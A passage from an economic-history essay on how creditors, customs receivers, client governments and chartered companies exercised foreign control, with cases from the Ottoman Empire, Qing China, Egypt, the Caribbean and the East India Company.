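They put the average fall at about 8 percentage points. Costa Rica accounts for over a third of the total, and the median fall was about 5 points. Borrowing was becoming cheaper for many countries in these years, so they also subtracted the spread of Chile, which had paid its debts faithfully, and most of the fall remained.

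They made a second estimate from the prices at which governments sold new bonds. Suppose that a bond promises a return of *R* per cent, that British bonds pay *r*, and that investors expect to lose everything in a default. If *p* is the chance of default, they break even when

*R*(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = *r*, which gives *p* = (*R* − *r*)/(*R* + 100).

With *R* at 8 and *r* at 3, for example, *p* is about 4.6 per cent. For the Ottoman Empire, the estimated chance of losing everything fell from 4.9 to 1.7 per cent, and for Egypt from 4.4 to 0.6. The estimated chance rose slightly for Nicaragua, which was borrowing after a war.

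These figures do not show that force caused the improvement. The countries had spent almost half of the earlier period in default, and spreads usually fall once a government settles with its creditors, however the settlement comes about. Mitchener and Weidenmier cite Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer, who found that a default added about 500 basis points to a country's spread, of which only 90 remained a year after a settlement. Much of the fall in the table may therefore reflect the settlements. Force mattered if these governments would not otherwise have settled. Mitchener and Weidenmier think most would not have, since the governments had defaulted repeatedly before the interventions and hardly ever did so afterwards. But Argentina resumed full payment without any gunboats. The powers also usually intervened where they had strategic interests, so the 12 cases are not a fair sample of defaulters.

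Three of the six countries that gave up railways or land to private creditors defaulted again within ten years. Costa Rica and Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic, each handed over railway assets and then defaulted again. Santo Domingo began to pay reliably after American officials took over its customs houses in 1905, and Costa Rica settled after the United States threatened in 1911 to do the same there. Comparing each country with itself avoids the problem of comparing different countries, although Costa Rica's good record covers only two years before the study ends.

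Sending gunboats also achieved less than supervising a debtor's finances. Gunboats got old debts paid, but only Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire, where foreigners supervised the finances for many years, later borrowed large new sums in London.

### Collecting Ottoman taxes for the bondholders

The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854, during the Crimean War, and by the early 1870s it was borrowing every year. It suspended part of its interest payments in October 1875 and defaulted fully in 1876. *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’* (Stolz, 2021) describes how angry investors packed a London hotel two weeks after the partial suspension was announced and chose the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders to represent them. A lawyer from the corporation's council told them that the debt came to £214.5 million and that, with so much at stake, the British government had a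 duty to interfere. Some of the corporation's members admitted that nobody could calculate the total or the British share with certainty.

The foreign secretary, Lord Derby, told the bondholders that people who lent to foreign governments did so at their own risk, the rule that Platt later emphasised. Within three years British policy had changed. Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1877–78, and when the European powers met in Berlin to revise the peace terms, they agreed for the first time to negotiate with the Ottoman government on the bondholders' behalf. Stolz attributes this only partly to the corporation's lobbying, since the powers had long wanted a say in how the Ottomans ran their government and the defeat gave them an opportunity.

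In December 1881 the sultan's government issued the settlement as its own law, the Decree of Muharrem. It set up the Ottoman Public Debt Administration under a council that represented the creditors. Most members represented Europeans, and one represented local bankers. The staff, mostly Ottoman subjects, collected specified revenues, including those from salt, stamps, spirits, fish and silk. The administration sent the money directly to the creditors' banks, so the finance ministry could not spend it first.

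At first the administration collected a little over a quarter of state revenue. By 1914 its share had grown to about half, or 14 million of an expected 28 million liras, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017). The army, navy and gendarmerie were due to take 8.5 million of the rest, leaving under 6 million for everything else.

Historians have often called this economic imperialism, and these figures help explain why. The Ottoman government could not easily make up the money elsewhere, because it needed the powers' consent to raise customs duties. In 1914 it asked for a 4 per cent increase. France and Russia agreed conditionally, but Britain and Germany blocked it over a dispute about the Baghdad railway.

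The bondholders, however, had no interest in keeping those duties low, because a richer treasury was more likely to pay its debts. European merchants wanted cheap access to Ottoman customers, so creditors and merchants from the same country could want opposite things from the Ottoman government. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, quotes Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian bondholders on the council and complained that the "fetters of a contractual trade regime" stopped the state from raising money it needed for reform.

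Birdal argues that the administration drew the empire further into the periphery of the world economy, but also introduced new techniques in the industries it supervised and made the country safer for foreign investors. He rejects both the nationalist view that it was merely a tool of European imperialism and the liberal view that it brought progress. Tunçer (2020), in *Leveraging Foreign Control*, puts more weight on what the government gained. He argues that foreign control improved the government's credit because the government was willing and able to cooperate. Cooperation gave it access to cheap loans and helped it contain powerful people in the provinces.

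If the administration caused the spread to fall from 6.9 to 1.8 points, the gain was large, since a fall of that size would save a government about 50,000 liras a year on a loan of 1 million. Ottoman ministers could have wanted the arrangement to work for much the same reasons as Robinson's collaborating elites. But they had accepted it only after bankruptcy and a lost war, and cheaper loans did not give them back the taxes they had signed away.

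The creditors had controlled half of the Ottoman Empire's revenue, but in 1914 they could not stop it from going to war against their own countries once it had found another lender. In August the government suspended payments on all its debts, including those it owed to the administration. The French and British council members calculated that the empire would stay neutral if it could not afford its army, so the administration tried to protect its revenues from government seizure. But Germany offered to lend the government 5 million liras in gold, and in November the empire entered the First World War against Britain and France.

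By March 1915 the administration had agreed to issue paper money for the Ottoman government. 1914-1918-online explains that the administration did not want to offend a government that could still take the rest of its revenues.

### The foreigners who ran China's customs

In China, foreigners were assessing customs duties long before the government had large foreign debts. Before 1842, China's ruling Qing dynasty confined Western trade to the southern port of Canton. British merchants smuggled opium into the country, and Britain went to war in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed the merchants' stocks. The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, opened four more ports, including Shanghai. China had to open dozens more of these "treaty ports" over the following decades. The treaties also kept China's duties low and exempted foreigners from its courts.

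In 1854, rebels held Shanghai and had driven out the Chinese customs collectors. Foreign diplomats worried that the treaty system would collapse if nobody collected the duties. Horowitz recounts in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that they arranged for foreign inspectors to do it temporarily. Local Qing officials liked the results and kept the system after the rebellion. The inspectors also began work in Canton after British and French forces seized it during the Second Opium War. After the war ended in 1860, the Qing government took over the service and extended it to every treaty port.

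The foreign staff worked out what each ship owed, but merchants paid the money directly into Chinese banks. The service also reported its assessments to Beijing, so the central government knew what each port should have received and had a firmer hold on customs revenue than on other taxes.

Horatio Nelson Lay, the first head of China's Maritime Customs Service, overestimated his authority. In 1862 he bought a fleet of steam gunboats for the Qing to use against the Taiping rebels. When the ships arrived, Chinese officials learned that the British commander had agreed to take orders only from Lay. Lay also demanded high rank and threatened to take over collecting customs duties. The Qing dismissed him and sent the ships back to Britain.

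His successor, Robert Hart, ran the service for over forty years and told his staff that it was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". He became a trusted adviser in Beijing. Customs revenue paid for much of the dynasty's modernisation and guaranteed the loans that funded its reconquest of the western region of Xinjiang. Up to 1895, the treaties that fixed the duties gave Britain more control than the service did. Most of the service's senior officers were British, but the Chinese government could dismiss them and had already dismissed one.

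China's defeat by Japan in 1895 changed this, as did the foreign invasion that crushed the Boxer uprising in 1900. The Qing had to pay heavy indemnities and borrowed abroad to pay them, with customs revenue as security. Foreign governments now had a direct interest in who ran the customs service, and the British minister extracted a promise that Hart's successor would be British. The Qing still put the service under a new revenue bureau in 1906 to reduce the service's influence, and ignored the diplomats who protested.

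The revolution of 1911 removed that restraint. Many ports were in provinces that had declared independence, so it was no longer clear which government should receive the duties. Francis Aglen, who had just replaced Hart, agreed with the foreign representatives that the service would now collect and hold the duties itself and pay the foreign creditors. Lay had lost his job for demanding this power. Aglen wrote that the service had become practically independent in financial matters, "resting in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers".

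The powers were prepared to use force to protect this arrangement. In the early 1920s Sun Yat-sen, leader of the Nationalist Party, demanded a share of the customs duties for his government in Canton. The powers sent warships in December 1923, when he seemed about to seize the customs house there.

### What the treaty ports did to China's economy

Keller and Shiue (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War*, tried to measure whether the treaty ports helped or harmed the Chinese who lived near them. Few records of local interest rates survive, so they estimated the rates from grain prices. A merchant who stores rice from the harvest until spring has money tied up in it, and the price must rise enough to cover the interest. The faster grain prices rose between harvests, the higher local interest rates must have been. They then compared prefectures (China's administrative districts)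 before and after foreigners opened a port or consulate there, with prefectures that had neither as a control group.

Between 1821 and 1899, interest rates in Chinese prefectures with a port or consulate were about 2.4 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. This was a large effect, as the average rate was about 7.5 per cent. A weaker effect reached up to 450 kilometres from the ports. Rates were no lower where there were more foreign banks, and consulates seemed to matter more than ports, so Keller and Shiue think foreign courts made lending safer. The affected prefectures also had about 13 per cent more Chinese-owned industrial firms, though China had only 356 such firms by 1899.

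Keller and Shiue also found that protests by secret societies, many of which opposed the dynasty, were about 50 percent more frequent in prefectures within 150 kilometres of a port or consulate. They take this as a sign that the foreign presence weakened the Qing state.

Their method cannot measure how much China as a whole lost from the treaties. If every prefecture lost equally because Beijing could not raise its tariffs, a comparison between prefectures would show no loss. Interest rates were also rising across China, from about 6 per cent early in the period to 9.5 per cent near its end, so the ports may have protected nearby areas from part of a general decline without making credit cheap.

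### How the two institutions ended

The Ottoman Public Debt Administration stopped collecting taxes soon after the empire ended. The Turkish republic, founded in 1923 after a war against Allied occupation, refused to let foreigners keep collecting its revenue. But that year's peace treaty divided the debt among the empire's successor states, which were still paying it towards the middle of the century.

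The Chinese took back control of their customs service rather than abolishing it. The Beijing government dismissed Aglen in 1927. Two years later the Nationalists, who by then controlled most of the country, chose Hart's nephew Frederick Maze to run the service, although the British Foreign Office wanted someone else and Japan was pressing for its own candidate. China also regained the right to set its tariff. Maze promoted Chinese officers and supplied the new government with badly needed revenue while still paying the foreign debts. Horowitz points out that Britain lacked the means or the will to project power in Asia as it once had.

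After Japan invaded in 1937, Maze kept his headquarters in Shanghai against his government's orders and gave in to Japanese demands over appointments. The service split in two during the Pacific war. Its last foreign head, the American L. K. Little, moved to Taiwan with the Nationalists in 1949 and resigned the following year.

### Who did the fighting

Foreign creditors could run a tax office without soldiers, but they seldom gained control of one unless the debtor had recently lost a war or had reason to fear one. Russia had just beaten the Ottomans when the powers took up the bondholders' cause. Japan's victory left China with an indemnity, for which it pledged its customs revenue. Greece accepted foreign financial control in 1898 as part of the peace terms after losing a war to the Ottomans. In these cases the creditors' governments gained control over revenue through wars that other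 countries had fought. In Egypt they did some of the fighting themselves, and a dispute that began over debt led to British occupation.

The two empires accepted different terms that they would otherwise have refused. The Ottomans gave up a share of their taxes, and suspended payment as soon as a European war gave them the chance. The Qing chose to employ Hart, so his service is poor evidence of foreign control. But they did not choose low duties, and the governments after 1911 did not willingly leave their customs revenue in foreign hands, as Sun's attempt to get some of it shows. Foreigners thus controlled particular revenues in both countries for decades, which gave them influence over what governments could afford but not control over war and peace.

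Running the revenue controls from day to day cost the stronger powers almost nothing, because the debtor paid for it. China's customs service deducted its own expenses from the duties before Beijing received anything. Force was more expensive, and the powers that used it wanted to be repaid. After the blockade of Venezuela, a tribunal at The Hague ruled in 1904 that Britain, Germany and Italy should be paid first, because they had borne the expense of making Venezuela settle. Creditors from countries that had sent no ships, including the United States, had to wait.

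## Whether client governments spare a power the cost of occupation

Foreign inspectors could run a customs house, but somebody still had to govern the rest of the country. An outside power that did not want to do this itself needed a client regime. In *Indirect Rule*, the political scientist David Lake describes the arrangement as an exchange in which a local group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers and receives that state's support in return.

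A power that rules through a client government faces a problem of delegation, like an owner who hires a manager. The manager has his own interests, so the owner has to use rewards and threats to keep him working. Client rulers are harder to manage because they lose support at home when they obey a foreign power.

Suppose that a client has support *s* and faces opponents of strength *r*. The patron's money and arms add *a*, and obeying the patron loses the client *d*. It needs the patron if *s* is less than *r*, and it can obey and survive if *s* + *a* − *d* is at least *r*. Both are true only when

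*r* − *a* + *d* ≤ *s* < *r*.

As an invented example, suppose a ruler needs support of 10 to survive alone (*r*), the patron's help adds 4 (*a*), and obeying the patron's demands takes away 1 (*d*). The client's own support must then be at least 7 but less than 10. If the demands take away 3, the minimum rises to 9. If they take away 5, it rises to 11, and no suitable client exists because a ruler with that much support doesn't need a patron. The patron must then ask for less or send more help, which may mean sending its own troops.

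Lake made the same point about Afghanistan, where he said the United States wanted "legitimate states and weak rulers who are dependent on us" and could not get both, according to Clark University. But Eli Berman and Lake compared nine cases in *Proxy Wars* and found that clients typically comply when the patron fits its rewards and punishments to their domestic politics, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. Even an obedient client can be expensive to keep in power and may drag its patron into unwanted conflicts, as Fordham notes in a review of Lake's book.

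### Egypt, 1875 to 1882

In 1875 Egypt was a self-governing Ottoman province under a hereditary ruler, the khedive Ismail, who had pledged almost all its revenue to lenders in London and Paris. Tunçer traces what followed in a chapter of Pénet and Flores Zendejas's *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies* (2021). The Ottoman default that October also ended Ismail's credit. In November he sold the British government about 45 per cent of the shares in the Suez Canal for around £4 million, but by April 1876 he could not pay his short-term debts.

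Foreign control then grew in steps. In May 1876 a debt commission began receiving the taxes pledged to creditors. Britain at first refused to nominate a member because it did not want to interfere in Egypt's internal affairs. In November Ismail accepted two controllers, one British and one French, to supervise revenue and spending. The settlement fixed the main debt at £59 million and required Egypt to pay 7 per cent of it, about £4.1 million, each year in interest and repayment. After a bad harvest and a war between Russia and the Ottomans, Ismail had to give up his estates and govern through a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works.

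In April 1879 Ismail dismissed the two Europeans, with the support of landowners and of army officers angry about cuts. The powers pressed the Ottoman sultan to depose him, and in June his son Tewfik took his place. Tewfik obeyed the powers as Ismail no longer would, but he was a weaker ruler and soon could not govern.

Tewfik brought back the controllers, and an 1880 law reserved part of the revenue for the creditors. Landowners feared higher taxes, officials resented the Europeans taking senior posts, and religious leaders objected to Christian rule. Colonel Ahmed Urabi gave these groups military support, and in September 1881 his troops surrounded the palace and forced Tewfik to change his government. Britain and France declared their support for Tewfik in January 1882, which made him look even more under their control. Egypt's assembly then claimed the right to vote on the part of the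 budget not pledged to the debt, and within weeks Urabi was minister of war.

British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. Riots there in June killed about 50 Europeans and many Egyptians. On 11 July, after the French ships had left, the British fleet bombarded the city's forts. A British army defeated Urabi in September.

William Gladstone's government meant to leave Egypt once Tewfik was secure, and for decades British ministers kept promising to withdraw. The last British troops left the canal zone in June 1956, six weeks before Egypt nationalised the canal company. Britain kept the client government as well as the garrison. The khedives stayed on the throne, with British advisers in their ministries, while the British consul-general, Lord Cromer, held the real power from 1883 to 1907. He could not freely change the budget, though, because France insisted on keeping the debt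 commission.

### Who caused the collapse

In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Robinson and Gallagher, writing with Alice Denny, argued that Britain went into Egypt reluctantly, to protect the canal after order broke down. British leaders had "not the least ambition to turn Egypt into another India", according to a passage that The Victorian Web quotes. Gladstone had promised to end British expansion, as E-International Relations notes, but he invaded two years after his election. Historians who accept this reading think a local partner failed in Egypt, and they see annexation or occupation as the last resort.

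In his 1986 article *The Victorians and Africa*, Hopkins looked for the causes in Britain instead. British economic interests in Egypt were large and growing, and both Conservative and Liberal governments had defended them since 1876. On this reading, Britain's own demands had helped to produce the crisis it was responding to.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gladstone's promises to leave are good evidence that he did not want a colony, but they do not explain why Tewfik's government fell. Hopkins has the better case on that question. Urabi's supporters objected to foreign control of taxes, jobs and the army. Urabi also left the canal open until the British used it to invade. Gladstone had over a third of his investments in a loan secured on Egyptian revenue, though this does not prove he was swayed by it.

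Tunisia fits the idea of occupation as a last resort less well. It had been under an international finance commission since about 1870 and was still paying its creditors in early 1876, after the Ottomans had defaulted. France still made it a protectorate in 1881, after raids across the Algerian border. The other powers, except Italy, had come to accept French predominance there. Tunçer argues that the commissions in both countries obstructed the strongest power by giving rival creditors a say. Occupation therefore removed foreign competitors as well as local opponents.

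### The United States in the Caribbean

After defeating Spain in 1898, the United States occupied Cuba. Before its troops left in 1902, it made the Cubans add the Platt Amendment to their constitution. The amendment limited Cuba's foreign debts and treaties, provided for American naval bases, and allowed the United States to intervene to preserve Cuban independence or orderly government.

The American right to intervene gave Cubans who lost an election a reason to rebel, since disorder could bring the Americans back to hold a new one. President Tomás Estrada Palma won re-election by fraud in December 1905, and in 1906 his opponents took up arms. Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, recount that the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, found that the government controlled only a few cities. He printed letterhead for an American governor's office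 and ordered the marines to land. Charles Magoon, who followed him as governor, stayed until 1909 and bought off opponents with government jobs, as Cuban presidents had done.

By then President Theodore Roosevelt had extended the American claim to the whole region. The Hague ruling of 1904 had entitled the powers that blockaded Venezuela to be repaid first, so other creditors had reason to send ships too. That December Roosevelt announced that the United States might act as "an international police power" in the Americas if governments there misbehaved. His policy became known as the Roosevelt Corollary because he presented it as following from the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning to Europe to stay out of the hemisphere.

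Roosevelt applied it first in the Dominican Republic, where civil war had lasted for years and President Carlos Morales was asking for help. Under an agreement of January 1905, Americans would collect customs duties, use up to 55 per cent of them to pay debts and give the rest to the Dominican government. The Senate refused to approve it, so Roosevelt went ahead without a treaty. Arroyo and Maurer describe a frontier guard of Dominicans under five American commanders, which cost $103,923 in its first 20 months. Four armed patrol boats cost another $73,489. Rebels had paid for their wars by seizing customs houses, and they mostly stopped once Americans were inside.

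In a separate 2005 article, Mitchener and Weidenmier used weekly bond prices to study how investors responded to the Corollary. They found that the average price of government debt in countries within the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent after Roosevelt announced the policy and showed that he would enforce it. They argued that the United States had provided a public good by increasing peace and financial stability. Coyne and Davies (2007), in *Empire*, objected that such studies neglect the accompanying "public bads". The bond prices also measure only what creditors expected to gain, whereas American taxpayers and Caribbean populations bore the burden of enforcement. They reflect expectations from when the policy was new and still cheap.

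Indirect control of the Dominican Republic spared the United States the cost of occupation only for a time. Dominican rebels learned to raise money in the countryside, and the country fell back into civil war in 1912. US Marines occupied it from 1916 to 1924.

The United States helped to overthrow President José Santos Zelaya of Nicaragua in 1909. The new government asked for an American customs receivership and hinted that it might otherwise have to seize money from American companies, so the client could use its own weakness to put pressure on its patron. When a revolt threatened the government in 1912, marines came to save it, and American forces stayed, with one short break, until 1933. Revenue did not rise, so Washington paid its client in other ways, buying rights to a canal route it never used and leasing islands it never occupied.

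US marines landed in Haiti in 1915, after a mob killed the president. The new government then signed a treaty that gave Americans control of customs, the budget and the police. The marines stayed until 1934.

Arroyo and Maurer also tested whether receiverships raised revenue and so made governments stable, as their planners had hoped. They compared Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1899 to 1931, allowing for changes in trade prices and for lasting differences between countries, and found that revenue was lower under American receivers. Countries already in trouble might have been more likely to get a receiver, but the result held when Arroyo and Maurer allowed for earlier trends and when they predicted receiverships from factors such as the sailing distance to New York, which the Panama Canal had shortened for some countries.

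This is weak evidence that receivers reduced revenue, because the comparison includes only eight receiverships and American investment was concentrated in unusual places, but it is better evidence that they did not raise revenue much. Arroyo and Maurer suggest that the foreigners disrupted informal arrangements without replacing them with anything effective. In Peru, the president had invited an American to run the customs, but staff routinely disobeyed the American's orders, and somebody threatened him with violence when he insisted.

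### What Cold War clients bought

During the Cold War the United States often supported clients in secret. In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) used declassified documents to count a country as a client in each year from 1947 to 1989 when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had installed its leader or was helping the leader stay in power. Chile counts as a client from 1964 to 1970 and again from 1973, when the CIA backed Augusto Pinochet, but not in 1971 and 1972 under Salvador Allende. Of 166 countries, 51 were clients at some point, typically for 21 years.

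They compared each country's trade in client years with its trade in other years, allowing for worldwide changes, income, distance and Soviet interventions.

| Trade, relative to national income | Estimated change in client years |
|---|---|
| Imports from the United States | +29% |
| Imports from all countries | No clear change |
| Exports to the United States | No clear change |

The estimate of 29 per cent is a difference in logarithms read as a percentage, and the exact figure is 34 per cent. Clients were not importing more overall, so they must have switched from other countries' products to American ones. The increase was largest in goods that American firms were relatively poor at producing, which is hard to explain by freer trade. The estimated effect also rose with the government's share of the economy, from about 10 per cent where government spending was 8 per cent of national income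 to 37 per cent where it was 28 per cent. Berger and colleagues conclude that client governments were buying American products themselves. Extra American aid and loans could explain at most 16 per cent of the effect.

Imports of American goods showed no significant change before a CIA intervention and rose in the first full year after it. This makes it less likely that the CIA intervened where American sales had just fallen and would have recovered anyway. A test based only on year-to-year changes gave a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect, which Berger and colleagues attribute to interventions that began or ended partway through a year.

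Buying worse goods from a patron seems like something a government would otherwise refuse to do, but the sums were small. At the sample average, purchases of American goods rose from 0.20 to 0.26 per cent of the client's national income, or about $6 million more a year for a country with an income of $10 billion. Sales on that scale would not have paid for a war, and fear of communism seems to have been the main reason for the interventions.

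### A client that collapsed

American support for a client government in South Vietnam led to a war. The United States backed Ngo Dinh Diem, who took office in 1954, and paid for most of his army. It pressed him to broaden his government, but he relied on his family and a small circle of loyalists, and he might have lost his position if he had shared power. After his forces attacked Buddhist protesters in 1963, American officials let his generals know that the United States would not oppose a coup. The generals killed Diem that November, and a series of short-lived governments followed. None was strong enough to hold off the communists, and American combat troops landed in March 1965.

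By 1969 the United States had about 543,000 troops in South Vietnam, or roughly one for every 32 inhabitants. Relative to population, that was about 14 times the size of the British garrison in Upper Burma in 1890, though Britain did not have North Vietnam's army to fight.

The size of the American commitment to South Vietnam weakened US leverage over the client government, because a threat to abandon the country was hard to believe while half a million Americans were defending it. The threat worked once they were leaving. In late 1972, President Nguyen Van Thieu rejected a draft peace agreement because it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. President Nixon warned that he would sign without him and cut off aid, and Thieu gave way in January 1973. His government fell in April 1975.

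### How often clients led to occupation

Egypt and South Vietnam are famous because they went so badly. A fairer count would include every country that a power tried to control through a client government. No complete list exists, but Tunçer names six countries in the Middle East, North Africa and the Balkans where foreigners supervised the finances before 1914, and Arroyo and Maurer name nine American receiverships.

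| What happened | Countries |
|---|---|
| Occupation came first, or at the same time | Cuba, Haiti |
| Occupation came later | Egypt, Tunisia, Nicaragua, Dominican Republic |
| No occupation to maintain the control | Ottoman Empire, Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece, Panama, Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador, Liberia |

If Cuba and Haiti are left out, informal control ended in occupation in four of 13 countries. The share would be lower if the count included places such as Siam and Argentina, where foreigners had influence but did not run the treasury. The share was probably also much lower during the Cold War, since the United States fought large wars in very few of the 51 countries that Berger and colleagues identified.

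These counts have their own biases. Berger and colleagues included only interventions that succeeded in installing or keeping a leader, so they left out Angola, where the CIA backed a rebel movement that never took power. The receiverships are not a fair sample either, because Argentina and Brazil had modern navies and were never likely to be placed in receivership.

A power can also avoid occupation when its control fails. Ecuador took away its American customs director's authority in 1929, about a year after winning the diplomatic recognition it had wanted from the United States. In 1979 revolutions overthrew American-backed rulers in Iran and Nicaragua. The United States did not invade either country to restore them, so it avoided the cost of occupation but lost both clients.

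## Whether a company can dominate without a state

Creditors, customs receivers and client rulers all ultimately depended on some government's soldiers. To dominate a country by itself, a company would have to raise its own army or find a way to do without one. The English East India Company raised an army and came to rule most of India. United Fruit and Anglo-Iranian Oil had no armies in the twentieth century, and SpaceX has none today, but countries have relied on their plantations, oilfields or satellites.

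### What a charter gave

In 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade with Asia. A charter of 1661 also let their company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, send warships and soldiers to defend its posts, and try its own people under English law. The Dutch parliament had given the Dutch East India Company much the same powers in 1602, including the right to sign treaties. Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) uses the term company-states, coined by the historian Philip Stern, for firms like these that traded for profit but could also fight, negotiate and govern.

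The East India Company's English charter did not bind anyone in India. The Company opened its trading posts at Surat, Madras and Calcutta with the permission of Indian rulers. It went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686 and lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb let it resume trading after it begged his pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. For its first century and a half, the Company was an armed trading business that prospered mostly by staying on good terms with stronger states.

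### How the Company came to tax Bengal

Mughal power crumbled after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and provincial governors became independent rulers. In 1756 the ruler, or nawab, of Bengal captured Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it for the Company with the help of a Royal Navy squadron, and in June 1757 he met the nawab's army at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. But Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the nawab's army, had agreed to hold back in return for the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot.

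Mir Jafar became the Company's client and promised it 10 million rupees. He could not keep up with its demands, so in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim tried to end the tax advantages of British traders, and the Company went to war with him. In August 1765, after the Company had won, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

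| Clive's forecast | Millions of rupees a year |
|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 25 |
| Civil and military costs | −6 |
| Allowance to the nawab | −4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | −2.6 |
| Left for the Company | 12.2 |

The surplus was worth about £1.65 million a year, or nearly £10 million over six years. But the Company actually kept about £4 million in the first six years, according to parliamentary figures that Romesh Dutt reprinted in his economic history of British India (1902). It used £9 million of the £13 million that remained after the allowance, the tribute and the cost of collection for civil and military spending.

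Shareholders had already voted to spend some of the money on dividends of up to 12.5 per cent, and from 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year as its share. Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought it had killed a third of the population. He admitted that tax receipts had hardly fallen, because officials had "violently kept up" the collection.

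By 1772 the Company could not pay its debts or its customs duties in London. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan, and named a governor-general and council to run Bengal. A further act in 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. The Company still had an army that no British politician commanded directly, but it could not survive without credit in London and a charter that Parliament had to keep renewing.

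### Who paid for the army

Before Plassey, the Company shipped silver to Bengal to buy cloth. Afterwards it bought much of the cloth with Bengal's taxes. It also used the taxes to hire Indian soldiers, called sepoys, who served under British officers. These soldiers conquered other provinces, whose taxes paid for more soldiers. Historians' estimates of the Company's army in the early 1800s range from about 150,000 to 260,000 men. The higher figure would have made it about twice the size of the British army.

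The conquests did not pay for themselves. By Dutt's figures, the Company collected about £15.4 million in India in 1805–06 and spent £17.4 million. It borrowed the difference, and Indian taxpayers owed the interest. The garrison in Upper Burma shrank after the fighting ended, but the Company kept acquiring new frontiers to defend.

The Company passed the cost of occupation on to the occupied population, so British taxpayers and shareholders had little reason to object to the next war. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833, but guaranteed that its shareholders would still receive a dividend of 10.5 per cent, or £630,000 a year, out of Indian revenue.

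Recruiting soldiers from the people it ruled was cheap for the Company, but also risky. In May 1857 sepoys of the Bengal army mutinied, and the rising spread across northern India. The British government sent its own troops to help suppress it and took over the Company's territories and forces in 1858. Suppressing the rising cost about £40 million, which Britain added to India's debt.

### The other company-states

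The Dutch company also began as a trader and turned to conquest. It wanted to be the only buyer of nutmeg, which grew almost only on the Banda Islands in what is now Indonesia. The islanders kept selling to others despite treaties they had signed, so in 1621 the company invaded. It killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants and brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees. War with Britain in the 1780s ruined the company, and the Dutch state took over its possessions and debts in the 1790s.

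Companies did worse where European states and settlers were close enough to compete with them. The Dutch West India Company lost its colony in Brazil in 1654 and went bankrupt twenty years later. The Hudson's Bay Company lasted longer in northern Canada because it needed indigenous trappers to bring it furs and made little attempt to govern them. It came closer to informal empire than the companies operating in Asia did, at least until it sold Canada its territorial claims in 1869–70.

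European governments revived company rule in Africa in the 1880s. The British South Africa Company conquered what is now Zimbabwe with its own police, but paid no dividend until after it gave up governing in 1923. Krause points out in a review of *Outsourcing Empire* that Phillips and Sharman are more interested in the companies than in the empires. The word "outsourcing" suggests more planning than there usually was. News from Bengal took about six months to reach London, so ministers learned of the Battle of Plassey long after it was over.

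### Bananas and a borrowed army

United Fruit, an American company founded in 1899, grew bananas across Central America and owned the railways and docks it used to export them. It was often the only large employer for miles. Economists call a dominant buyer of labour a monopsony and expect it to hold wages down.

In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) studied how the company affected living standards in Costa Rica, where it held a large land concession until 1984. They compared places just inside and just outside the old boundary, along a stretch where its position was unrelated to land quality. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that households inside were 29 per cent less likely to be poor. The advantage shrank after the company left but did not disappear. They attribute it to the housing, schools and hospitals that the company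 built to keep workers from leaving. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they add that a company like this can make people worse off where workers cannot easily move.

The result concerns neighbouring districts and does not show who governed Costa Rica, since a firm can improve its workers' housing and still dictate a country's tax law. It does show that even a near-monopolist had to compete for workers who could go elsewhere.

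In Guatemala the company had won generous tax exemptions from the dictator Jorge Ubico, and by the 1950s it was the country's largest landowner. President Jacobo Árbenz began to redistribute unused estates in 1952. For one block of about 210,000 acres, his government offered the company roughly $627,000 in bonds, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded $15.9 million on the company's behalf. In June 1954 a small rebel force organised by the CIA crossed the border, the army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned. His successor gave the land back to the company.

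Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that United Fruit's lobbying was central to the American decision to overthrow Árbenz. The company did have friends in Washington, including the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whose old law firm had worked for it. Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that the Americans acted mainly because Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, and would probably have done so even if United Fruit had had no business there. The order of events favours Gleijeses. In 1952 the CIA planned to ship weapons to the rebels on a United Fruit vessel, but the State Department cancelled the plan. Within days of Árbenz's fall, the American Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company settled by agreeing to set up a competitor out of its own assets. United Fruit could ask the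 American government to intervene, but it could not order it to, or protect itself from that government's lawsuit afterwards.

### Iran's oil, 1951 to 1953

Anglo-Iranian Oil, now BP, had a stronger claim on its government, which had owned just over half of its shares since 1914. It produced all of Iran's oil exports and ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. In 1950 it paid about three times as much in British tax as it paid to Iran. The Iranian parliament voted to nationalise the industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the next month.

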